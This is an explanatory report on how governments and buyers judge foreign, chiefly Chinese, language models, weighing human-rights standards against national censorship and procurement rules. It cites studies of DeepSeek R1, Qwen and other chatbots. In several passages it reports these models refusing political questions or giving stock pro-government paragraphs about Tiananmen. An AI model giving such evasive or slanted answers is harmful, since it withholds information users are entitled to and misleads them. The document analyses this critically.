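# Evaluating foreign AI models against universal values or national standards, and the weight of state censorship laws

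## Foreign AI models and the standards they are judged by

A foreign AI model is one whose developer is subject to the law of a country other than the user's. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading language models, so for most of the world these models are foreign. Governments, companies and public bodies have to decide whether a model developed under different laws and politics suits their purposes, and by what standard to judge it. The question is most pressing for Chinese models, because Chinese law makes developers responsible for what their models say on political subjects, and anyone can download many of the best Chinese models for free. People disagree about whether that law should decide the matter by itself or be weighed alongside how the model behaves in tests.

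### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment (a "token") at a time, calculating each token from the text before it. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, after developers have collected and filtered the text.

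Developers can first shape what a model can say about politics by filtering its training text, but this method is imprecise. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, argue that the scale of the data makes it practically impossible to keep out everything a censor would object to. Training text that includes much of the internet probably contains accounts of forbidden events.

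Next, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward the outputs they prefer and penalise the others, often using ratings from people. This teaches the model to be polite and to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. The same method can teach it to refuse to answer a question about the Chinese Communist Party, and the two refusals look much alike to an outside observer.

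In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek. They first tried an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, but an OpenAI model also declined about 83% of them, largely because the prompts were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. So they built a new collection, dropping every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe and keeping those that R1 still would not answer directly. A refusal is weak evidence of political censorship unless other developers' models will answer the same question.

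The last layer is software that developers put around the model. It checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it recognises. Ablove and colleagues observed this layer in March 2025 by decrypting the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbots. When they asked Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, who the leader of China is, the data that reached the browser contained an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen displayed a warning about inappropriate content.

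### Hosted services, open weights and derivative models

That exchange shows why "is this model censored?" is often too vague, since the answer depends on how one accesses the model.

With a hosted service, another company runs the model, and the user reaches it through an app or a programming interface. That company sees what the user types, applies its own filters and can change the model's behaviour at any time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the company is the Chinese developer, the data may go to China, where the government could get it by legal or extralegal means. A company outside China can host the same model, which removes most of this risk.

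An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run on their own machines and modify. The user's data then stays at home and the developer's filters stay behind. What the model learned in post-training comes along with the weights. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 kept its political refusals when they ran it privately: asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it skipped the written reasoning with which it normally begins and declined to answer. Outright refusals were in fact the rarer symptom. Across the roughly 10,000 prompts in their collection, about 97% of R1's responses were stock statements favourable to the Chinese government. (They selected the prompts because R1 censored them, so this is a breakdown of how R1 censors and not an estimate of how often.)

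Nobody can recall open weights after release. This protects buyers from quiet changes by the developer to copies they already hold, but it also prevents the developer from repairing those copies.

A derivative model is made by training an existing model further, or by training a new one to imitate its outputs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek itself used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. When Fortune (2025) ran one of these small models on a laptop, the model answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs. It would also discuss Xi Jinping, but not whether he had done anything bad, a question it would answer about Donald Trump. This was a journalist's informal trial of one small model, but it shows that a derivative can behave differently from the service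 that shares its name.

A model built from another country's model is also hard to classify as foreign or domestic. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its flagship language model, so a Singaporean public product is built on Chinese weights. In July 2026 the US administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covertly using Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to build Kimi K3 (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*). The Chinese government rejects such accusations as groundless.

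### Why the question became pressing

Chinese chatbots had been refusing political questions for some time, but few people outside China had reason to care until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60. Investors were alarmed, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

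Cheap open-weight models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others followed. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), cumulative downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in late July 2025, and by February 2026 about 70% of new derivative models were based on Chinese models. American firms use them too. Chan and O'Brien found that the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was using Kimi K3 for daily work, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was moving to Chinese models to cut costs.

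The most recent usage figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models. In the week ending 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of its nine busiest models were Chinese, and they accounted for 111 trillion tokens, against 19 trillion for the three American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore handled at least 53% of the week's tokens. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine, and the platform's weekly traffic was about 7 trillion tokens.

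Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted about 2 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models between January and mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade-promotion council (CCPIT).

Neither figure measures market share. OpenRouter's count leaves out consumer apps, the developers' own interfaces and every copy that runs on private machines. Download counts can overstate or understate use, as Lambert and Brand explain, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it. Big firms also seem to be moving more slowly than independent developers. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid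 AI cost crunches*, found open-weight models of any origin "far from the norm" in large companies, with many executives still experimenting. A cautious reading is that Chinese models are now a normal choice for software developers and are therefore used in products whose users may not know it.

### One question under different standards

A standard here is a criterion for judging whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. A universal standard is one that its supporters say binds or suits all societies, usually drawn from international human rights law. A national standard is one that a state or group of states sets for models used on its territory or by its agencies.

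In June 1989, the Chinese army ended weeks of pro-democracy protest in Beijing by force, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more. A model asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" might give that account, decline to answer, or offer a smooth paragraph about the government restoring order and the country's progress since.

A human rights standard naturally starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The factual account meets this standard, but the refusal and the smooth paragraph fail it because each withholds information that the user asked for and that no one has a good reason to hide. The standard applies regardless of the developer's nationality, so an American model that hid a killing by American soldiers would also fail.

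The verdicts are reversed under the Chinese national standard. China's rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values", and the factual account is the only answer a company could not safely let through. Ablove and colleagues put this question to the five chatbots. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao blocked the question every time, in both simplified and traditional Chinese characters, before the model began to reply.

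The United States has its own national standard. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and among other things it measures how often a model repeats inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. By this standard, the factual account passes and the smooth paragraph fails. The refusal repeats no narrative, so its score depends on the evaluator's marking rules.

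The American and human rights standards mostly agree about Tiananmen, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in scope and purpose. CAISI's measure covers only one foreign party's talking points, and an American model could score well on it while being evasive about other subjects. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a buyer in Brazil or Kenya who treats CAISI's score as a neutral measure of truthfulness is adopting an American choice about which falsehoods to count.

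### Three meanings of "decisive"

The claim that China's censorship law is decisive could mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when they argue about it. Suppose a city council wants a model to help staff draft letters and answer residents' questions, and it has two candidates. One is a Chinese open-weight model that refuses to answer the Tiananmen question even when it runs on the council's own machines. The other is a local firm's derivative of that model, which answers the question fully.

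The strictest view excludes a model because of the law alone. The council rejects the Chinese model without testing it, because its developer is subject to a law that requires censorship. Bans on DeepSeek on government devices take roughly this form. The best argument for this view is that a test covers only a limited set of questions put to one version, while the law will still bind the developer when the next version comes out. The view is harder to apply to models derived from Chinese ones. Excluding only models from developers bound by the law would admit the local firm's model with whatever tendencies it inherited, but excluding every model built on those developers' weights would rule out a large part of the world's supply of open models, including many from the council's own country.

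Another view is that the law makes a values test decisive. On this view, the council does not reject any model because of its nationality. It tests for political honesty because of the law, and treats the result as pass or fail. It therefore rejects the Chinese model and accepts the derivative, provided nothing else is wrong with the derivative. A critic would reply that letters about parking permits have little to do with 1989, and that the council is letting one narrow test override privacy, accuracy and cost. A defender could answer that nobody knows in advance which residents' questions will turn out to be political.

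The mildest view is that the law only changes how test results are read. The same refusal is more likely to reflect state policy when it comes from a Chinese model than when it comes from a Norwegian one, and a clean score from a Chinese model is a reason to try again in Chinese before relaxing. After that the council weighs the result with everything else. The counts by Ablove and colleagues give this view some support. They put 80 questions to each chatbot in English and in both forms of written Chinese, 240 queries in all. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of them at least once and Doubao blocked 14, although both companies operate under the same national rules. The law was a poor guide to how much a given service would block. (The counts cover visible blocking only, though, and a company whose model has already learned to steer around a subject has less need of a filter.)

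The distinction matters because evidence that settles the question on one view may be irrelevant on another. Proof that the derivative model answers every political question frankly would satisfy a council that relies on a values test, but not someone who thinks the censorship law is reason enough to reject the model.

It makes sense for the council to start by choosing its standard, universal or national. It then assesses how the planned use would affect people's rights and privacy, and reads the developer's home law to learn what kind of interference to look for. Next, it tests the model for political censorship. If the answers appear censored, the council needs to find out whether the state caused this, since gaps in the training text can produce similar answers, and whether further training can fix it without making the model worse at other tasks. Finally, it decides how much weight to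 give the law against these findings. If the council thinks the law alone rules a model out, it can stop after reading the law.

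## Deciding which values count as universal

A council that wants to hold a foreign model to a universal standard has to decide which values are universal, and on what grounds. People defend such claims by pointing to treaties that states have joined, reasons that ought to persuade anyone, surveys in which people everywhere give similar answers, or an overlap between religions and philosophies that otherwise disagree. These grounds support different lists of values. Democracy, for instance, has strong philosophical defenders and wide support in surveys, but it has a weaker basis in treaty law than privacy or free expression does.

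### What states have agreed to

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Declaration protects privacy (Article 12) and opinion and expression (Article 19), rules out discrimination (Articles 2 and 7), and makes the will of the people, expressed in genuine elections, the basis of government (Article 21). The United Nations describes it as embodying "universal values that transcend cultures, nations and regions". However, states took on no legal duty by voting for it, and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote.

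The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) turned most of this into binding law. It protects free expression "regardless of frontiers" (Article 19), prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy (Article 17), and requires equal protection of the law without discrimination (Article 26). The Covenant has 175 parties. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it does not bind China, although a state that signs a treaty is still supposed to avoid acting against its purpose.

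China has ratified other treaties that protect some of the same rights. Article 13 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the freedom to seek and receive information in almost the same words as Article 19, and every eligible state except the United States has joined that convention. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people a similar freedom. China therefore has a treaty obligation to let children and disabled adults seek information, within limits, but no such obligation to other adults. A test based on consent is definite and easy to check, but its results depend on which treaties governments found convenient to sign.

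A state can also join a treaty but opt out of parts of it by entering a reservation. *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017), from the Geneva-based Centre for Civil and Political Rights, counts the parties with reservations or interpretive declarations on each article.

| Value | Covenant article | Parties with a reservation or declaration, March 2017 | Treaties that bind China on it |
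|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | 1 | Conventions on children and on disability |
| Free expression | 19 | 10 | Conventions on children and on disability |
| Non-discrimination | 26 | 6 | Conventions on race, women, children and disability |
| Genuine elections | 25 | 6 | None (the convention on women covers only equal access to whatever elections take place) |

The ten entries for free expression are milder than the number suggests. Four European states wanted to keep licensing broadcasters, five others tied the article to the European Convention on Human Rights, and India tied its limits to the Indian constitution. No state on the list claimed a general right to suppress criticism of its government. (The count leaves out reservations to the Covenant as a whole.)

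American participation has large gaps too. In its *Reservations and Declarations*, the United States declared the Covenant's main articles "not self-executing", so Americans cannot enforce them in court without further legislation. It also refused to restrict constitutionally protected speech under Article 20, which requires states to ban incitement to racial or religious hatred. Eleven European states objected to other American reservations, mostly on the death penalty and cruel punishment, but none objected to the one on Article 20.

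Even full parties to the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* can suspend some rights in a declared emergency. Armenia suspended Articles 17 and 19 under martial law in September 2020, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

### Reasons that would hold anywhere

Treaties record what governments accepted, but a government may reject something its people have good reason to want. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that a value is universal if people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable, even if some do not yet see it that way. Gandhi, for example, called non-violence a universal value even though not everyone practised it.

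Sen gave three reasons for counting democracy as a universal value: taking part in political life is valuable in itself, elections and a free press make rulers answer for their mistakes, and public discussion helps people work out what they need. The best-known evidence concerns the second reason. Sen observed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. In China's famine of 1958–61, close to 30 million people died while the government left its failed policies in place for three years. With no opposition and no free newspapers, little bad news reached the leadership, and officials misled each other about the harvest.

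This is a good argument for free information, because nobody disputes that people want to avoid starvation. It is a weaker argument for competitive elections, because a defender of one-party rule can point to the hundreds of millions of people who have left poverty in China since 1978 under a government that faced no election. Sen replied that the evidence across countries shows no general economic advantage for authoritarian rule, but this only removes an argument for autocracy and doesn't provide one for elections. More broadly, when a test is based on reasons, nobody has the authority to settle disagreements about it. Even if a philosopher is right about a value that half the world's governments reject, a procurement officer has no way to prove it to them.

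The political scientist Jack Donnelly offered a position between the two in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007). Donnelly dropped the claim that all cultures have always believed in human rights, which is false of Europe too. The paper argues that people need these rights now because modern states and markets threaten them in similar ways everywhere, and that nearly all states have accepted the rights in law. It allows more local variation in how a right is interpreted than in the broad concept, and the most in how the right is implemented. How a country licenses television stations is a matter of implementation, but it is hard to describe keeping the whole population from learning that the army killed protesters as a local way of implementing free expression.

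### Surveys and overlapping traditions

Surveys seem to offer a more democratic test because they ask people instead of governments or philosophers, but people who endorse the same value may mean different things by it. In the World Values Survey, large majorities in most countries, including China, have said that living in a democracy is important to them. Shi and Lu (2010), in *The Shadow of Confucianism*, found that many Chinese respondents understood democracy as rule by capable leaders who look after the people's interests. These respondents and a Swedish sample could all agree that a model should "support democracy" and still expect quite different answers from it.

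Censorship also distorts surveys of public opinion. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, first asked people directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90% said yes. They then used a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. Support measured this way was between 50% and 70%. A survey in a country that punishes dissent cannot show that its citizens are content with censorship. Even if a majority were sincerely content, it would not be entitled to give up other people's right to know.

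The remaining test is whether people who disagree on reasons can agree on conclusions. The philosopher John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus" in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Citizens with irreconcilable religions can each support the same political principles from within their own beliefs, and Rawls thought this more stable than a truce, which lasts only as long as neither side can win. The Declaration's drafters relied on something similar. Peng-chun Chang, a Chinese diplomat and vice-chair of the drafting commission, argued for leaving God and nature out of the text so that people of any belief could accept it. A Confucian might condemn the concealment of Tiananmen because officials have a duty to confront a ruler who does wrong, and a utilitarian might condemn it because governments repeat the mistakes they hide.

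The overlap shrinks as more societies join. Rawls designed the idea for citizens of one democracy, and he settled for a much shorter list of rights when he wrote about relations between peoples in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He counted Articles 3 to 18 of the Declaration as human rights proper, subject to interpretation. That range includes privacy (Article 12) but not free expression (Article 19). Rawls would tolerate a "decent" society without elections or equal freedom of speech, provided that it consulted its people, allowed dissent and gave dissenters a serious reply. A government that erases the record of a protest does not meet these conditions.

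### "Asian values" and the Chinese position

In the early 1990s, several Asian leaders, most prominently Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, argued that human rights as the West understood them did not suit societies that put order, family and community ahead of the individual. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments, including China's, accepted that human rights are universal but added that states must consider them in light of national and regional differences.

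Much of the criticism came from Asia. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied to Lee in *Is Culture Destiny?* (1994) that Asia had democratic traditions, citing the Confucian philosopher Mencius on the people's right to remove a bad king. Sen pointed out that no single set of values covers a continent with more than half of humanity, and that the people who spoke for Asian values were mostly those in power. Later history also counts against the cultural argument. South Korea and Taiwan, both with deep Confucian roots, became democracies. In Hong Kong, huge crowds held a vigil for the dead of Tiananmen every June until the authorities stopped it in 2020, so readers of Chinese evidently do want to discuss the subject where they are free to.

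Beijing's objection to universal values concerns power more than culture. In April 2013, the Communist Party's General Office circulated an internal notice known as Document No. 9, which listed seven ideological dangers. One was the promotion of "universal values", which the notice described as an attempt to weaken the theoretical foundations of the Party's leadership. Another was "historical nihilism", meaning accounts of the past that undermine the Party's version. A Chinese court later imprisoned the journalist Gao Yu for leaking the notice abroad.

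China accepts that some values are shared. At the UN in 2015, Xi Jinping named peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom as the "common values of humanity". In the official Chinese view, "universal values" are a way of presenting Western institutions as the only acceptable form, while "common values" leave each country to decide how to realise them. China's mission to the UN took the same position in December 2026, describing a human rights path that fits "China's national conditions" and a system of "whole-process people's democracy", as quoted in People's Daily's *China refutes U.S. accusations on human rights* (2026).

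Two parts of this position deserve a serious answer, and the first concerns which rights get attention. *China calls for closer global cooperation on human rights governance* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva called for more weight on economic, social and cultural rights. China has ratified the covenant on those rights, but the United States has not. These rights matter for AI too, because a capable model that costs almost nothing may do more for the right to education in a poor district than an expensive one with a better record on political questions. A universal standard that covers only privacy, expression and non-discrimination leaves out that benefit.

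The other part concerns double standards. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States stayed away from the UN's regular review of its human rights record for the second year running. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in the story, but the complaint is fair. Inconsistent American behaviour is a reason to apply the standard to American models too, but it doesn't excuse Chinese ones.

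The weakness of "common values" as a standard is that each government judges its own compliance. If Beijing decides what freedom requires in China, a factual account of Tiananmen, a refusal to discuss it and a paragraph that smooths it over are all compatible with freedom, so evaluators cannot use the standard to distinguish them.

China's proposals for AI governance are easier to apply. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes forming blocs along ideological lines. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A buyer in Nairobi could reasonably ask whether a model complies with that provision if it gives Kenyan schoolchildren Beijing's account of Taiwan.

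### UNESCO, the OECD and "democratic values"

China has accepted a good deal of human rights language about AI. In November 2021, China and the other 192 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its principles include privacy, fairness and non-discrimination. It also asks states to ensure that those who build and run AI respect freedom of expression and access to information in "automated content generation", which fairly describes what a chatbot does. The United States was not among the adopting states because it had left UNESCO. It rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

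The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and a few dozen countries now adhere to them. The principles cover much of the same ground but add respect for "democratic values". The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) builds on them and refers to the "shared values underpinning like-minded democracies". That phrase accurately describes the values of a group, but it is misleading for an evaluator to present the same list as universal.

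Neither the UNESCO text nor the OECD text is legally binding, so the difference between them is who has agreed to what. The G20 blurred that difference in June 2019, when its members, including China, endorsed AI principles that were taken from the OECD's and included the phrase "democratic values". A buyer could cite this endorsement to the Chinese government, but one phrase in a summit annex is a weak basis for a universal standard.

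"Democratic values" are contested partly because the phrase is vague. Article 25 of the Covenant protects a fairly definite right to vote in genuine elections, though it does not mention political parties. It is harder to say what that right would require of a language model. If a user asks whether one-party rule can ever be legitimate, some democrats would want the model to answer "never", but Article 19 also protects the opposite opinion, and a good answer would probably set out both. In contrast, testers can measure whether a model leaks personal data, withholds information or gives worse answers about one ethnic group than another, so privacy, expression and non-discrimination can go into a universal standard with some confidence. A council that also wants to test for democratic values should define them and label them as its own choice or that of its allies, which makes this part of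 its test a national standard.

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* arrives at the same three rights. The initiative, whose members are technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, argues that human rights law gives everyone a shared set of norms, whereas most frameworks for "responsible AI" offer no consistent guidance on rights. It also applies these norms to restrictions on using foreign models, warning that such restrictions can entrench geopolitical bias and stigmatise people and companies from the targeted country, which raises a question of discrimination.

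### Two refusals under Article 19

Free expression is not absolute, so a standard based on it needs a way to separate acceptable refusals from unacceptable ones. Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides one. A restriction must be set by law and be necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, explained how to apply this test in *General comment No. 34* (2011). The test does not assume that a country is a democracy. Unlike the Covenant's articles on assembly and association, it does not require limits to be "necessary in a democratic society".

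The Covenant binds governments, not models or developers, so a company that chooses on its own not to write rude limericks has not breached Article 19. An evaluator can still apply Article 19's test by asking whether a state could justify ordering a given refusal. For refusals to discuss Tiananmen, such an order in effect exists, because Chinese law holds developers responsible for political content.

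The Committee counts a restriction as set by law only if it is public, is precise enough for people to know how to behave, and does not give its enforcers unlimited discretion. China's duty to "uphold the core socialist values" is public, but a developer cannot tell from those words which sentences about June 1989 are allowed. Ablove and colleagues found a wide gap between Baidu's and ByteDance's blocking under the same national rules, which is consistent with this vagueness but only suggestive evidence of it. The refusal probably fails this test, though a more carefully drafted law could fix the problem.

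The Chinese government would cite public order or national security, which are both on the list of legitimate aims. The list does not include protecting the ruling party from embarrassment. The Committee considers that a government cannot use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm security, and that it should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. The facts about an army killing its own citizens are plainly of public interest.

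The refusal most clearly fails the requirement that a restriction be necessary and proportionate. A state must show the precise threat and "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". It must also choose the least intrusive measure that would work. It is hard to name any specific danger from telling a student what happened 37 years ago, and silence on the whole subject is about the most intrusive measure available. China could answer that outsiders underestimate how fragile order is in a country of 1.4 billion people. But the UN Human Rights Committee declines to give governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning extra deference to their own view of local conditions, so China would have to produce evidence.

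Suppose a user in a country that bans incitement to religious hatred asks a model for a leaflet urging readers to drive a religious minority out of a named neighbourhood, and the model refuses. A criminal code that clearly defines incitement meets the requirement that a restriction be provided by law. The aim is to protect the rights of others, and the Committee accepts that "others" can include the members of a religious or ethnic community. The leaflet names its target and calls for action, so the link to the harm is direct. The refusal is narrow if the model will still explain the history of such campaigns or translate an existing leaflet for a prosecutor. Article 20 requires states to ban this kind of incitement, although any ban must still satisfy Article 19(3).

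The refusal is not certain to pass because "illegal hate speech" means whatever a national law says it means. In some countries that includes insulting a religion, and the Committee regards blasphemy laws as incompatible with the Covenant unless they target incitement. It takes a similar view of general bans on mistaken opinions about history, which include some European "memory laws" as well as Chinese rules on the past. A model's refusal to discuss any disputed historical claim is therefore hard to justify under the Covenant, in France as well as in China. The US constitution protects much hateful speech that stops short of inciting imminent violence, so an American evaluator might mark down as over-cautious a refusal that a German one would require.

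The test is harder to apply when a model answers with a smooth paragraph. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 does this far more often than it refuses. Nothing is visibly withheld, so the evaluator has to identify what the paragraph leaves out and then ask whether a state could justify ordering that omission. The test gives the same result for the deaths in Beijing.

### Whether states can write the standard that judges them

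A sceptic might say that governments wrote these rules for themselves. They chose the wording, added reservations and elect the Committee, so the standard is likely to be lenient about their own abuses. China can add that it never agreed to be bound by the Covenant.

States elect the Committee's 18 members, but under the Covenant the members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than one can come from any country. The Committee has often read the text more strictly than governments would like, as the passages on blasphemy and memory laws show. Parliaments also write laws that bind their own members, and nobody considers those laws worthless for that reason. If anything, a promise that a government made against its own interest is better evidence of a shared value than one that required no sacrifice.

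The sceptic is right that enforcement is weak. The Committee's general comments are authoritative but not binding, and individuals can complain to it only about states that have joined a separate protocol, which neither China nor the United States has done. This is almost no use to a victim of censorship who needs a remedy. But a buyer needs only a test that it can apply and defend, not a way to punish anyone.

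China's failure to ratify the Covenant matters little to a buyer. A council choosing a chatbot is deciding what to offer its own residents, so the relevant consent is its own state's. Brazil and Kenya are both parties to the Covenant, and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that the duty to respect free expression extends to local authorities. A Brazilian or Kenyan council can therefore apply Article 19 to a Chinese or American model without approval from China or the United States. Singapore has not joined the Covenant, so a Singaporean agency that wanted to apply the same test would have to rely on the UNESCO recommendation or on reasons like Sen's.

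## Using a national standard instead

A Brazilian council that is free to apply Article 19 may still prefer a national rule. An official who turns down the cheapest bid may have to defend the decision against the losing company, and a published national requirement gives firmer legal grounds than a UN committee's interpretation of a treaty. A national rule can also be more precise, since Article 19 does not specify what a model should call a disputed island. And if the rule turns out badly, voters can remove the people who wrote it, although they have less control over an order that a president signs alone than over a law from an elected parliament, and none over rules from China's internet regulator.

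The other reason to use a national standard is that it draws on local knowledge. In October 2023, Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a small trial model that its researchers had made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Chinese text. Users soon found that it named Xi Jinping as the country's leader and gave China's National Day, 1 October, as Taiwan's. The researchers had used training data from mainland China, converted into the characters that Taiwan uses. No censor was involved, and a list of questions about Tiananmen might well have missed the problem. It took people who knew Taiwan to notice it, and the academy withdrew the model within days.

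The main drawback is that two states' standards can guarantee that each state fails the other's models. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while the US government tells its agencies to buy only models whose developers have not deliberately built in ideological judgments. A model that fully meets the Chinese standard has such judgments built in, so it fails the US standard before it is even tested, and a model that meets the US standard cannot promise what China requires. A buyer in Nairobi can't use these failures to judge which model is more honest, because they reflect differences between the two countries' laws.

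*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a research centre under China's industry ministry was also recruiting companies to help build a national benchmark. Its six dimensions include "value alignment" as well as some that any country might choose, such as privacy and robustness.

### The American purchasing rule

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally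 encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first principle would suit almost any country, but the second is recognisably American. Under the order, DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which a universal standard would also condemn, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both concepts, and a buyer in another country might reasonably want a model to explain them. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that of the ideologies in question "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

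In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued implementing guidance that softened the wording. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for a minimum set of documents, including an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, and a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

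For sensitive uses, agencies can also ask which parts of the training happened outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. The second question applies as much to an American company that adjusted its model for European discrimination law as to a Chinese developer. In both cases, the foreign law is a factor for the agency to weigh and does not by itself exclude the model.

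The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then had to turn this into contract language. Its June 2026 draft, as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, fine-tuning or instructions to the model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops the ban on such judgments. Contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses,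 and may suspend a model at any time.

The clause also has terms on the origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control of models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, contractors need not pass these terms down to suppliers of fully open models, whose weights, code and training data are all public. The exception does not cover models released with weights alone, which include most of the popular Chinese ones. So the same contract can set terms on both a model's answers and its origin. The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking is due to follow.

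The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides model contract language for enforcing both principles.

How much the guidance changes depends on who checks compliance. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that it relies on sellers' evaluations of their own products and asks agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation was part of a coalition that complained to the budget office about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The coalition said Grok had repeated Holocaust-denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and was therefore neither objective nor neutral. As of March 2026 the administration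 was expanding Grok's use. Hickok is a party to the dispute, but the example shows that the effect of a strict national standard can depend on whether the government wants to enforce it against a favoured supplier.

### A separate test for Chinese models

The instruction to test foreign models is in the AI Action Plan, issued the same day. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It includes no equivalent study of American models and American talking points. It also directs NIST to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

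In a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, the plan dismisses international frameworks, including the UN's, as vague codes that either clash with American values or show the influence of Chinese companies.

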